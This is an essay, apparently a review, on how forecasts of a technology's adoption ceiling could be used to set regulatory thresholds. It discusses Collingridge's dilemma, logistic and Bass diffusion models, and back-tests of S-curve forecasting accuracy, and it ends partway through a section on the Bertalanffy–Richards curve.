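# Using forecasts of a technology's eventual scale to set governance triggers today

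## Why the timing of control depends on a forecast

Some laws impose their heaviest duties only when a technology or service reaches a certain size. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, for instance, the strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, a tenth of the population, according to the European Commission's *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). A governance trigger is a measurable condition like this one, which brings duties or powers into force when someone meets it, and the number in it is the threshold. Legislators have to pick the threshold before they know how far the technology will spread, so their choice rests on a forecast even if nobody writes it down.

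Adoption, or penetration, is the share of possible users, households or firms that use a technology at a given date. It tends to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then flattening at a ceiling. The ceiling determines how much growth remains when adoption reaches a trigger's threshold. Suppose the trigger is set at 10% of households. If the ceiling is 80%, seven-eighths of the growth is still to come when the trigger fires. If it is 12%, the growth is nearly over by then, and if it is 9%, the trigger never fires.

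The date matters too, because rules take time to make. Lead time is the time between deciding to act and having a rule in force. Meanwhile, people invest in the technology, form habits around it and develop interests in keeping it, which makes it harder to change. Writers on technology call this process entrenchment.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, gave the standard account of why timing matters in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Early in its life they can change it, but they know too little to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

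Collingridge's example was the car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts that in 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with air pollution and lead in petrol or the effects on social life. By the time those effects were clear, change was hard, because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many, and people with a stake in the existing arrangement resist. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes a worse case, in which harm cascades through a complex system and a late intervention may not work at all, even if it is well informed.

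The claim about early ignorance is the weaker half of Collingridge's dilemma. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that new technologies often do harm in old ways, through the fuel they burn, the materials they use and the waste they leave behind, and that regulators can understand these without understanding the invention. Leaded petrol also fits the claim poorly. The United States chose it as its main motor fuel in 1925. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* records that Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told a conference on the subject that lead was as serious a public health menace as infectious disease, and that conditions would worsen so gradually that the poisoning would creep up on people. Germany and the United Kingdom phased the fuel out decades later. At least one expert had foreseen the harm while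 change was still fairly easy, so ignorance alone cannot explain the delay.

### Correctable decisions as the remedy

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) note in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that Collingridge never considered the dilemma insurmountable. He thought it hopeless to predict the social effects of a young technology, and he followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable. He therefore advised making decisions that are easy to correct, rather than relying on better forecasts. He called a decision highly "corrigible" when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake costs little, and they can undo it fast.

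Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, favouring low fixed costs where nobody knows what a correction would cost, and choosing many small units over a few huge ones. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

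*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a firm that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and that may ignore some of the harm to everyone else. The regulator's best policy in the model is a cap on how much the technology may grow per unit of time, adjusted as information comes in. This policy is best in the sense that it gives the strongest worst-case guarantee across all the ways the firm might learn or all the preferences it might have. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would have no reason to abandon it partway through. A regulator can cap speed without forecasting the technology's ceiling, which is a large advantage if such forecasts turn out to be poor, but it needs the power to slow the technology from the start.

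Critics of Collingridge's remedy mostly say that it costs too much or arrives too late. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* raises the "barn door" problem, that being able to reverse a decision doesn't help once the harm is done. Croy's objection is more fundamental. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, because somebody has to pay for monitoring, spare options and slower development, and nobody can say how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring air pollution any better than they could foresee the pollution. If prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge thought, nobody applying his remedy can tell sensible spending from waste.

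Croy concludes that prediction comes in degrees. People in 1990 could not foresee everything about the electric car, but they could foresee far more than anyone in 1908 could about the car. That seems right, so a forecast might be too crude to reveal a technology's social effects and still good enough to show when a decision is about to become hard to change.

### What a forecast of scale would add

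*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma: keep regulation agile, or try to predict early which futures a technology may bring. A forecast of scale is a narrow form of early prediction that covers only how widely people will use the technology, and by when. The hope is that scale is easier to predict than harm and can serve as a rough proxy for it.

Authorities first estimate the technology's ceiling to see whether it will ever be big enough to need a special rule. If so, they choose the adoption level beyond which control would cost too much and find the date, T, when the technology is forecast to reach that level. They have to decide by T − L, where L is the lead time.

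Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the critical level of adoption is 30% of households, that adoption is forecast to reach that level in 2034, and that a rule takes four years to make. The authorities then have until 2030 to decide. If adoption reaches 30% in 2031 instead, a rule they decide on in 2030 will come three years late. Waiting for more data would improve the forecast but leave less time to make the rule.

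A trigger helps because it lets lawmaking, the slowest part of the work, happen before the growth. Shein, the online fashion retailer, opened its EU marketplace to outside sellers in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly users the following February. Two months later, the European Commission placed it under the strictest duties. No legislature could have drafted and passed a law in that time, but the Commission only had to apply an existing threshold of 45 million monthly users. The speed of the case doesn't show whether that threshold was the right one.

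An agency can also use forecasts to estimate how much work a threshold will bring. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates how many AI models will pass various thresholds for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. If regulators underestimate the number of models, they may hire too few people or burden too many developers. For a threshold that moves with the field, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the paper forecasts between 6 and 35 models at 90% confidence, with a median of 14 to 16. The top of that range is almost six times the bottom, which makes it hard for an agency to plan its staffing.

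One reason to distrust the procedure, even when the curve-fitting is sound, is that forecasts of scale can bring about the scale they predict. Collingridge called this the hedging circle and used energy as his example. Planners assumed generous growth in demand, just in case, and built supply to match. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more energy, so demand grew. The forecast would therefore look accurate afterwards, even though it had helped cause the growth.

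The other reason is political. Parson cites work by Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows the sustainable catch for certain and political pressure pushes the chosen figure up. A threshold for a profitable technology would probably face the same pressure, and a wide range of forecasts makes a looser threshold easier to justify.

### Three meanings of "too late"

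The procedure requires a critical adoption level, which an adoption curve does not provide. People who say it is too late to control a technology may mean any of three things, and adoption is relevant to each in a different way.

They may mean that no legal power exists. Parson divides the capacity for control into legal authority, political support, administrative capacity and technical competence, and authorities can lack the first while having the other three. A lack of legal authority can block control at 1% adoption as easily as at 90%. A legislature can also grant that authority later, if it has the votes.

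They may mean that change costs too much. This is entrenchment, which Collingridge's phrase "costly and slow" describes. It is a matter of degree and depends on how much the authorities are willing to pay. Governments removed leaded petrol even after it had become the ordinary fuel of a motorised society.

Or they may mean that control is physically impossible, because there is no practical way to find or stop the users, whatever the law or the budget. Parson's closest example is home gene editing. Kits based on CRISPR, a tool for cutting and altering DNA, were coming on sale for about $200, and enthusiasts expected thousands of hobbyists to design microbes at home. Parson saw two options left: intervene earlier, at the stage of research and distribution, or let home gene editing go ahead uncontrolled. So even here, only one kind of control is impossible, the policing of individual hobbyists.

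Governance is infeasible when authorities can no longer impose a given kind of control at a cost they will accept. They may be unable to impose one kind of control on a technology but easily able to impose another. A control is infeasible if it is physically impossible or costs more than the authorities will pay. Lacking the legal power to impose it makes it infeasible only if getting that power would cost more than they will accept.

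The record since 1980 gives some reason to doubt that wide adoption usually makes control infeasible. Parson's review of environmental and safety risks in the United States and other industrial democracies finds that control often lags and then catches up. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before their emissions were controlled. Growth sometimes helped regulators, because a larger industry does more visible harm, which makes the case for control easier to win. Research also lowers the cost of the remedy. Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest instance of his dilemma, but Parson counts its operating safety as a success, partly because the risk is concentrated in a few facilities with competent operators. This suggests the number of places where a regulator can intervene may matter more than the number of users. Parson cautions that late control counts as a success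 only if the damage in the meantime is reversible, and that a few decades without disaster prove little about rare disasters.

### Four questions for each historical case

Adoption forecasters predicted sales, subscribers and households, but not the year in which control would stop being feasible, so there are no forecasts of that date to check for accuracy. Historians have to reconstruct it from other evidence, such as attempts at control and their outcomes, the cost of compliance, and court rulings. At best, they can place it between the last time a given kind of control worked and the first time it failed. Where nobody tried to control the technology, they can't set even those limits, and it is easy to mistake unwillingness to act for inability.

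Each historical case therefore has to answer the same four questions:

1. What did people forecast, and when?
2. What happened?
3. At what level of adoption did control succeed or fail?
4. Did the level of adoption explain the result?

The fourth question is the hardest because adoption rises along with the industry's wealth, the public's knowledge of the harm, and the regulator's experience. If adoption explains why control fails, the same kind of control should work below some level of adoption and fail above it, and that level should be roughly the same in more than one case. Collingridge's own example, the car, does not fit this pattern well. Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, when the car was already a mass product, and exhaust controls followed and worked, though slowly. Lack of knowledge seems to have been the main obstacle to controlling air pollution.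 But at the same level of adoption, dependence on the car for transport resisted control, and there the difficulty Collingridge described persists.

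## What early data can reveal about the ceiling of an S-curve

Choosing a threshold in advance requires an estimate of the ceiling while adoption is still low. The usual method is to fit an S-curve to the adoption figures so far and read off the level at which the curve flattens. This is easy to do, and the curve often fits the data very closely, but it can still be badly wrong about the ceiling. A little algebra shows why for the simplest S-curve.

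### The logistic equation

The logistic curve is the solution of this equation:

y' = k(1 − y/L)y

A logistic curve follows the equation y' = ky(1 − y/L), where y is adoption at a given moment, y' is the speed at which it is rising, L is the ceiling, and k is the proportion by which adoption grows per unit of time when it is still far below the ceiling. The term in brackets is the share of the ceiling that adoption has yet to fill. It starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 as y approaches L, which slows proportional growth. Adoption rises fastest at the inflection point, when it reaches half the ceiling. The solution to the equation is y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0))), where t is time and t0 is the date of the inflection point, so k, L and t0 determine the whole curve.

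While y is small compared with L, the bracket in y' = ky(1 − y/L) is almost 1, so growth is almost exponential. The ceiling slows early growth only slightly. When adoption is at 2% of the ceiling, its growth rate is 98% of k, and at 8% it is 92% of k. A forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from this slowing, which a small counting error can hide.

Pierre-François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician, proposed the logistic equation in 1838 to describe population growth. He chose the term that slows growth for its simplicity, and conceded in an 1845 memoir that one could make "an infinite number of hypotheses" about how growth slows (translated in part in Shulman, 1997, *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*). According to *Pierre-François Verhulst's Final Triumph*, by Kint, Constales and Vanderbauwhede, he checked the formula against population figures for France, Belgium,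 Essex and Russia that spanned only twenty years.

The English statistician Udny Yule, whose 1925 address Shulman reprints in part, noted that the early stages of a logistic curve are practically the same as exponential growth. He also pointed out that the percentage growth rate on a logistic curve falls from the start, so a technology whose percentage growth is steadily rising isn't following a simple logistic curve.

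### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, set out the other standard model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). It separates people who adopt on their own from people who copy earlier adopters:

y' = (p + q·y/L)(L − y)

The second bracket is the number of people who will adopt but haven't yet. The first is the chance that each of them adopts in the next unit of time. The coefficient of innovation, p, contributes the same amount to that chance however many others have adopted, while the coefficient of imitation, q, contributes more as the share of adopters rises. Published values average about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, with time in years. If p is zero, the model reduces to the logistic equation with k = q.

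Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the peak of sales and its timing well when he applied it to historical data. Estimating L from the first few years of sales is harder, and multiplying out the equation shows the difficulty:

y' = pL + (q − p)y − (q/L)y²

In the first years the last term is tiny, so sales depend almost entirely on the other two, where L appears only in the product pL. A market of one million people with p at 0.03 and a market of two million with p at 0.015 both start with 30,000 buyers a year, and they take a while to tell apart.

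*The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, recommends that forecasters use sales figures to estimate only p and q, and get the size of the market from another source, such as a survey of people's long-term intentions to buy. A company launching a product faces a small commercial version of Collingridge's dilemma because, according to the paper, sales data yield good estimates of the model's parameters only after several observations, by which time the company has already made its critical investment decisions.

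### A worked example with three readings

Because the logistic curve has three unknowns, three exact readings are enough to recover it. Let z = 1/y. On a logistic curve the gap between z and 1/L shrinks by the same factor in each equal step of time, so for three equally spaced readings

(z2 − 1/L)² = (z1 − 1/L)(z3 − 1/L)

and solving for L gives

L = (z1 + z3 − 2·z2)/(z1·z3 − z2²)

Suppose the true ceiling is 100% of households and three readings, taken a year apart, are 2%, 3.92% and 7.55%. The formula returns 100% with the exact values, but rounding them to two decimal places, as here, raises the result to about 106%. The table shows what happens if the last reading is too high or too low by 1% of its value, first for these early readings and then for readings that start five years later on the same curve.

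| Readings | Last reading 1% too low | All readings exact | Last reading 1% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3.92, 7.55 | ceiling 65, growth rate 0.70 | ceiling 100, growth rate 0.69 | ceiling 213, growth rate 0.68 |
| 39.5, 56.6, 72.3 | ceiling 95, growth rate 0.73 | ceiling 100, growth rate 0.69 | ceiling 106, growth rate 0.66 |

If the last early reading is 3% too high, the denominator of the fraction turns negative and there is no finite ceiling. Pure exponential growth through the first two readings would give 7.69 in the third year, and the logistic curve gives 7.55. That gap is the only evidence for a ceiling, and at a little under 2% of the reading, it is smaller than the 3% error.

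Real adoption figures are seldom so precise. A survey would need a random sample of roughly 120,000 households to measure 7.55% adoption with a standard error of 1% of that figure.

Early data give a better estimate of the growth rate, k, than of the ceiling, L. The error that swings the early ceiling estimate between 65 and 213 barely moves the early estimate of k, whereas later readings determine the ceiling well and the growth rate less well. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of a similar growth model that found the same pattern, with data informative about k but hardly about L before the inflection point, and the reverse after it. Early figures therefore carry usable information about speed, which matters for deciding when to act, even when they carry almost none about eventual scale.

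### Why early estimates tend to come out low

The three-reading example assumes that growth is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues drop that assumption. They replace the brake (1 − y/L) with any function that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling, and choose one that stays at exactly 1 until adoption reaches half the ceiling, so growth is purely exponential up to that point. They plot four such curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and any two of them coincide until the one with the lower ceiling reaches half of it. Even infinitely many error-free readings from the shared stretch would not distinguish them. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to those readings may still get a definite ceiling, but it will come from the choice of curve, and Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

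The first people to adopt a technology are often unlike those who come later, so data on early adopters may not show whether the majority will follow. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated epidemic in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. They run it under two quite different sets of assumptions about how immune each group is and how long people take to become infectious. The two case curves match for 18 days and then separate sharply.

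Collecting more early data doesn't reliably make a forecast more certain. *Predictability* (2020), a study of epidemic forecasting, fitted a model to complete, noise-free artificial data from the growing phase alone, and a wide range of futures were still consistent with it. The uncertainty did not shrink steadily as data points were added. An authority that postpones its choice of threshold by a year to get another reading may be just as uncertain about the ceiling afterward.

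Sandberg and colleagues observe that when the data are noisy, early estimates of the ceiling L tend towards twice the current level. On a logistic curve, this is the same as estimating that the inflection point is now. In one of their simulated epidemics, the estimated inflection date kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the real inflection point arrived. They add that twice the current level is in a sense a reasonable guess for someone who knows only that level, which suggests that fitting a curve to such data adds little.

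The same pattern appears outside simulations. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that world oil output would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have since kept predicting an imminent peak, but production has continued to rise. In July 2020 a paper using logistic curves forecast an eventual total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

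This bias can leave little warning before a governance trigger fires. Suppose the trigger is set at 25% of households and an analyst always estimates the ceiling at twice the current level. Until adoption passes 12.5%, the analyst will predict that the trigger will never fire. Adoption then has to double only once more to reach the trigger, which takes about twelve months if it doubles every year.

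Sandberg and colleagues also tested how well one can estimate a ceiling from a few early points. They took five readings from before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and a growth rate of 1, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then estimated the curve's three parameters, treating any ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely beforehand. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate.

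Those averages make the method look better than it is. Ignoring the readings and guessing the middle of the starting range would have given the right answer, 1. The noise was also larger than the first three true values, which run from 0.007 to 0.047. Supplying the growth rate removed most of the bias but raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.14 to 0.19. If those figures describe the scatter from run to run, the typical miss was a little under 0.2 with or without the growth rate, so it isn't clear that knowing it would help a forecaster who gets only one try. According to the paper, the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger than the averages suggest.

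Its practical advice is to treat a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound on the true one. It makes an exception for processes in which growth slows sharply as soon as it gets going, where the estimate is better read as an upper bound. A second exception follows from the algebra. If growth stays nearly exponential until, say, 80% of the ceiling and then stops abruptly, twice the current level will already exceed the ceiling once adoption passes the halfway mark.

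The lower bound isn't guaranteed either, as the 213 in the table shows. The three-reading formula passes exactly through every reading, so its estimate can be far too high or far too low, while the usual fitting programs work within constraints and tend to estimate too low. A rough lower bound is still somewhat useful. If even the early estimate is well above the proposed threshold, the trigger will probably fire one day. An estimate below the threshold is only weak evidence that the trigger won't fire, since the true ceiling may be several times higher.

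### The case for fitting once half the curve is in

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis, the best-known defender of logistic fitting, tested how reliable the method is. They generated artificial data from logistic curves, added errors of different sizes, hid varying amounts of the later data and fitted a curve to the rest, some 35,000 times. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each reading is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. Modis's *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) gives the confidence as 95% for much the same conditions.

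An error of 20% in the estimated ceiling would be good enough for many thresholds. Getting that close requires a good number of readings, so that their errors partly cancel out. Three are too few, because if the last of the later readings in the table were 10% too high, the formula would put the ceiling near 400.

In his contribution to *Forecasting*, a long survey of the field (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), Modis reports that some people trust no estimate of a ceiling made before the midpoint, and his own rule of thumb starts at about the same place. He also warns that fitted curves flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that larger errors in the data make this worse. His remedy is to run several fits that give extra weight to recent points and keep the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates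 was 18% too low ten years later. Modis attributed this to bad luck and pointed out that 18% was within the expected error, which is fair, although the bias would also make a forecast too low.

Their main disagreement is over whether growth can be presumed logistic. Debecker and Modis fitted logistic curves to data drawn from logistic curves, so they always had the right equation. Modis defends this by arguing that logistic growth is a natural law wherever something able to multiply competes for a limited resource, and that a good fit over a large part of the curve is itself evidence that the law applies. Sandberg and colleagues respond with curves that are identical up to the inflection point and then level off at different heights. They also cite Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known processes in 1998 and found that goodness of fit was a poor guide to which process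 had produced them. The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument, at least for a new technology, because Modis's argument requires data from a large part of the curve, which a regulator choosing a threshold in advance doesn't have.

A more basic problem with the rule of thumb is that nobody can know whether the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling. Fits to early data also tend towards a ceiling of twice the current level, so a forecaster will often wrongly conclude that the data cover half the curve and that the rule applies.

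This appears to be what happened to Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, two American researchers who rediscovered the logistic equation in 1920 and fitted it to US census counts from 1790 to 1910. Kint and colleagues write that the data made up only half of a logistic curve, and that Pearl and Reed forecast a ceiling of 198 million people by the end of the twentieth century. The 2020 census counted 331 million. The 1910 population of 92 million was a little under half of the forecast ceiling, but at most about 28% of the real one. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts that Pearl and others later predicted a series of ceilings for the world's population, which passed each of them without pause.

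A cruder sign of the midpoint, which doesn't depend on a fit, is that yearly additions start to shrink. They grow from 1.9 to 3.6 points in the early readings above and fall from 17.1 to 15.7 in the later ones. A fall can be temporary, though. Modis describes how daily COVID-19 infections in most of the United States rose and levelled off twice between March and July 2020, in two S-shaped steps. Infections rose past the first plateau within weeks, so it was not the ceiling.

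### When the ceiling is known from elsewhere

If the forecaster knows the ceiling L independently, only k and t0 are missing, and both can be estimated well from early data. On a logistic curve, ln(y/(L − y)) rises in a straight line with slope k, so the forecaster can fit a line through a few points. In the example with readings of 2, 3.92 and 7.55, the true midpoint comes 5.6 years after the first reading. If the ceiling is unknown, a 1% error in the last reading can put the estimated midpoint anywhere from 4.9 to 6.8 years after the first. If the forecaster knows that the ceiling is 100, the same error shifts the estimate by about two weeks.

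This is why Sandberg and colleagues only conditionally accept the rule, proposed by other researchers for epidemics, that forecasts become reliable once the total passes a third of the ceiling. The paper that proposed the rule had badly underestimated the ceilings. Sandberg and colleagues think the rule might hold where independent evidence or principle fixes the ceiling, L, for instance where a process is bound to run to full saturation, though even then the forecaster may need to know whether the curve is symmetric.

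The number of households looks like such an independent figure, since statistical offices publish it and it changes slowly, but it is only an upper limit on the ceiling. An epidemic normally stops growing well before it has infected everyone. In the simplest model, this happens once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population has been infected, where R0 is the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. That share is a third if R0 is 1.5 and two-thirds if R0 is 3, and early in an outbreak of a new disease R0 is uncertain. Knowing that a country has 30 million households is likewise not enough to tell whether 10 million or 28 million of them will ever want a particular device.

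Early data won't reveal a wrong assumption about the ceiling either. Suppose the true ceiling is 60% of households, and adoption starts at 2% and grows at the same underlying rate as before. The first three yearly readings are 2%, 3.87% and 7.27%. If an analyst wrongly assumes that every household will adopt and fits a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the curve will pass within half a per cent of all three.

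So the household count improves the forecast only when there is a separate reason to expect nearly everyone to adopt. The clearest case is a replacement for something almost every household already has, when the old version is going away, as with digital television once governments had set dates for switching off the analogue signal. For an optional new product, forecasters have to rely on surveys of intentions or comparison with earlier products. Lilien and colleagues note that well-documented earlier products are mostly the ones that succeeded, so the comparison makes any new product look promising. Curve-fitting tends to err in the opposite direction, producing ceilings that are too low, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

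The ceiling may also move. The basic Bass model holds the size of the market constant, but Lilien and colleagues list falling prices and growth in the target group among the things that can enlarge it. Modis says that a logistic forecast holds only under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of event that had already occurred during the period the data cover. These usually include competitors' launches, but they would not include a country's first serious regulation of a technology. A forecast used to set a trigger for such regulation may therefore stop applying once the trigger is met.

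## How accurate adoption forecasts have been across many products

Researchers can measure the error of S-curve forecasts by back-testing them on technologies whose adoption has already levelled off. They hide the data after a certain point, fit a curve to the rest and compare its forecast with the hidden figures. Repeating this for many technologies, from several points on each curve, gives an error rate that a regulator could attach to a new forecast.

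A close fit to early data can't replace this test, because curves with very different ceilings can fit that data equally well. Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) note in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* that the Bass model has lasted fifty years because it fits past data so well, but that forecasters still struggle to get reliable predictions from it.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compares how well five models predicted the number of households adopting solar in later quarters, which were not used to fit the models. The Bass model missed by 47% on average, while the best model, which represents each household as choosing between buying now and waiting, missed by 16%. The paper attributes the Bass model's error to the market being at an early stage, when adoption had not yet followed the S-shaped curve that the Bass equation needs.

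### Ceilings that move as the data come in

By the 1990s, marketing researchers had noticed that the ceiling estimated from a Bass model was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the end of the data. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, investigated this by refitting the model to twelve innovations as they added later observations. On average, when observed adoption rose 10%, the estimated ceiling rose roughly 5%, the coefficient of imitation, q, fell about 10%, and the coefficient of innovation, p, rose about 15%.

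If that relation held over a longer stretch, each doubling of adoption would raise the estimated ceiling by about 40%. A forecast that a trigger will never fire could then change to a forecast that it will fire soon.

Van den Bulte and Lilien tested whether the estimates drifted because the Bass model is wrong for these products. They generated artificial data from the model itself, and the estimates drifted by about the same amount. In conditions typical of marketing work, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and q 30% too high. The bias depended on the noise in the data, the number of observations and how far adoption still was from its ceiling. When they gave the model more free parameters for six of the innovations, the drift got worse.

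Forecasts made near the start of a curve are less accurate than the 20% figure suggests. Wagenvoort (2026), in the Oxford thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated 10,000 logistic curves and fitted each using only the data up to 5% of its ceiling. The median estimate was about 0.4 of the true ceiling, even with a fitting method that matched the noise in the data, and the bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve. Non-linear least squares, a very common method that fits the curve directly to the adoption figures, had a better median of about 0.7, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times it.

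Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, give a reason not to correct early estimates by mechanically scaling them up. They applied a more general model, which includes the Bass model as a special case and allows more lopsided curves, to simulated data and twelve real adoption records. Where a curve was more skewed to the left than a Bass curve, the Bass estimate of the ceiling rose as data came in, as Van den Bulte and Lilien had found. Where it was more skewed to the right, the estimate fell, so the early forecasts had been too high. A standard upward correction would make those forecasts worse, and the skew is hard to judge before most of the curve exists. This also weakens the advice of Sandberg and colleagues to read an early estimate as a lower bound.

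Baek and colleagues calculated how soon anyone could learn the ceiling from adoption counts if the Bass model were exactly right. When people adopt almost entirely by copying others, an unbiased estimate of the ceiling, N, needs on the order of N^(2/3) adopters. For a ceiling of one million, that is around 10,000 people, or 1%. Exponential growth takes two-thirds as long to reach N^(2/3) as to reach N, so by then about two-thirds of the time from launch to peak sales has passed.

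That is the earliest point when a good estimate is possible, and real forecasts do worse. Baek and colleagues tested theirs on US records of patient visits for flu-like illness, which spreads according to a closely related equation. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the forecasts of the peak's height were wrong by more than 50%. At the peak, around 40% were still wrong by that much. When the researchers supplied the true size of the affected population in advance, almost 90% of forecasts were within 50% of the actual height by the two-thirds mark. Their limit applies only to unbiased estimates from a product's own data, so forecasters who use outside information may do better.

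### Simple curves against complex ones

Meade and Islam (2001), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, reviewed the evidence on choosing between S-curve models. They concluded that no single model is best for every process and that simpler models tend to forecast better than complex ones. They also found it hard to beat a forecast that estimates one fixed ceiling from the data and ignores factors such as income and prices. Those factors do affect how many people buy something, but a forecaster who makes the ceiling depend on income has to forecast income too.

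Their remaining principle is that short-term forecasts are a good indicator of whether a model is appropriate. In practice, an analyst would hold back the last few observations and keep the model that predicts them best. But on Bemmaor and Lee's real data, the general model beat the Bass model one step ahead, and its accuracy then deteriorated faster at two and three steps. A regulator with a lead time of four years therefore needs to test models four years ahead, because accuracy at one year may be a poor guide to accuracy at four.

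MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, found further support for simple methods when a technology is in decline. Over short horizons, a straight line through the last three observations was at least as accurate as the S-curve models and the pooled judgement of managers with forecasting experience. The study used 25 records of decline, so the result may not carry over to growth, where a straight line misses the acceleration.

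### Forty-two technologies, from the halfway point

Parvin, Beruvides and Tercero-Gómez (2022), in *In Situ Technological Innovation Diffusion Rate Accuracy Assessment*, back-tested adoption forecasts for 42 US consumer technologies, including the telephone, the refrigerator and the tablet. They hid all data above 50% of each technology's final adoption, fitted a Bass and a logistic curve to the rest, and repeated this at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. For a technology that ended at 89% of the market, the 50% test used only the data up to 44.5%.

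They then compared the peak speed of adoption from each partial fit, in percentage points a year, with the peak speed from a fit to the complete record. The table gives the errors in per cent, and a positive error means the partial fit overestimated the peak speed.

| Share of final adoption in the data | Bass: mean error | Bass: standard deviation | Bass: lowest to highest | Logistic: mean error | Logistic: standard deviation | Logistic: lowest to highest |
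|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 52 | −44 to 266 | 28 | 64 | −53 to 286 |
| 60% | 12 | 49 | −42 to 254 | 23 | 60 | −47 to 273 |
| 70% | 1 | 17 | −33 to 56 | 7 | 20 | −38 to 61 |
| 80% | 0 | 15 | −25 to 66 | 2 | 15 | −25 to 70 |
| 90% | −2 | 5 | −16 to 9 | −1 | 5 | −15 to 7 |

Both models become much more accurate between 60% and 70%. Before that, a few very large overestimates raise the average error, but the median error at the halfway point is under 1% for the Bass model and 14% for the logistic.

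Parvin and colleagues count at most three outliers among the 42 technologies at any stage, which they regard as relatively low. However, they identify outliers from box plots, where the usual rule is that only values far outside the middle half of the data are outliers. When the middle half is wide, a forecast can be very wrong without being an outlier. At the halfway point, a logistic fit would have to put the peak speed at about double its true value to be an outlier under this rule.

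The benchmark used to judge these forecasts is also slightly uncertain. Even when fitted to complete records, the Bass and logistic curves give peak speeds that differ by 5% on average, by 25% for television and by 41% for the lockup automatic transmission in cars.

The more serious limitation for choosing a threshold is that this back-test measures peak speed, not the ceiling. A forecast can get the speed right and the ceiling wrong, because the errors in a Bass fit tend to offset each other. The peak speed of a Bass curve is L(p + q)²/(4q), where L is the ceiling. If the true p and q are the average published values, 0.03 and 0.38, and a fit makes the errors Van den Bulte and Lilien describe, with L and p 20% too low and q 30% too high, the fitted peak speed is still within 2% of the truth. A forecast this good on Parvin and colleagues' measure could therefore put the ceiling at 24% of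 households when the true ceiling is 30%.

The test also starts later than a regulator would want. Parvin and colleagues were interested in when firms should abandon a technology, and the second half of the curve matters most for that decision. A regulator setting a trigger needs the forecast while most of the growth is still ahead. Errors were larger for forecasts made at 50% of the curve than at 70%, and there is no reason to expect them to shrink at earlier points. As with Modis's rule of thumb, the regulator also would not know when adoption had reached halfway.

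### Back-tests that begin at 5%

Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, started much earlier. They assembled 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and made forecasts from points as early as 5% of the eventual ceiling. Their preferred model, the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, puts an exponent, β, on the term that slows growth:

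y' = ky(1 − (y/L)^β)

With β at 1 this is the logistic equation. They set β to 2/3 for every technology, which moves the inflection point from 50% of the ceiling to about 46%.

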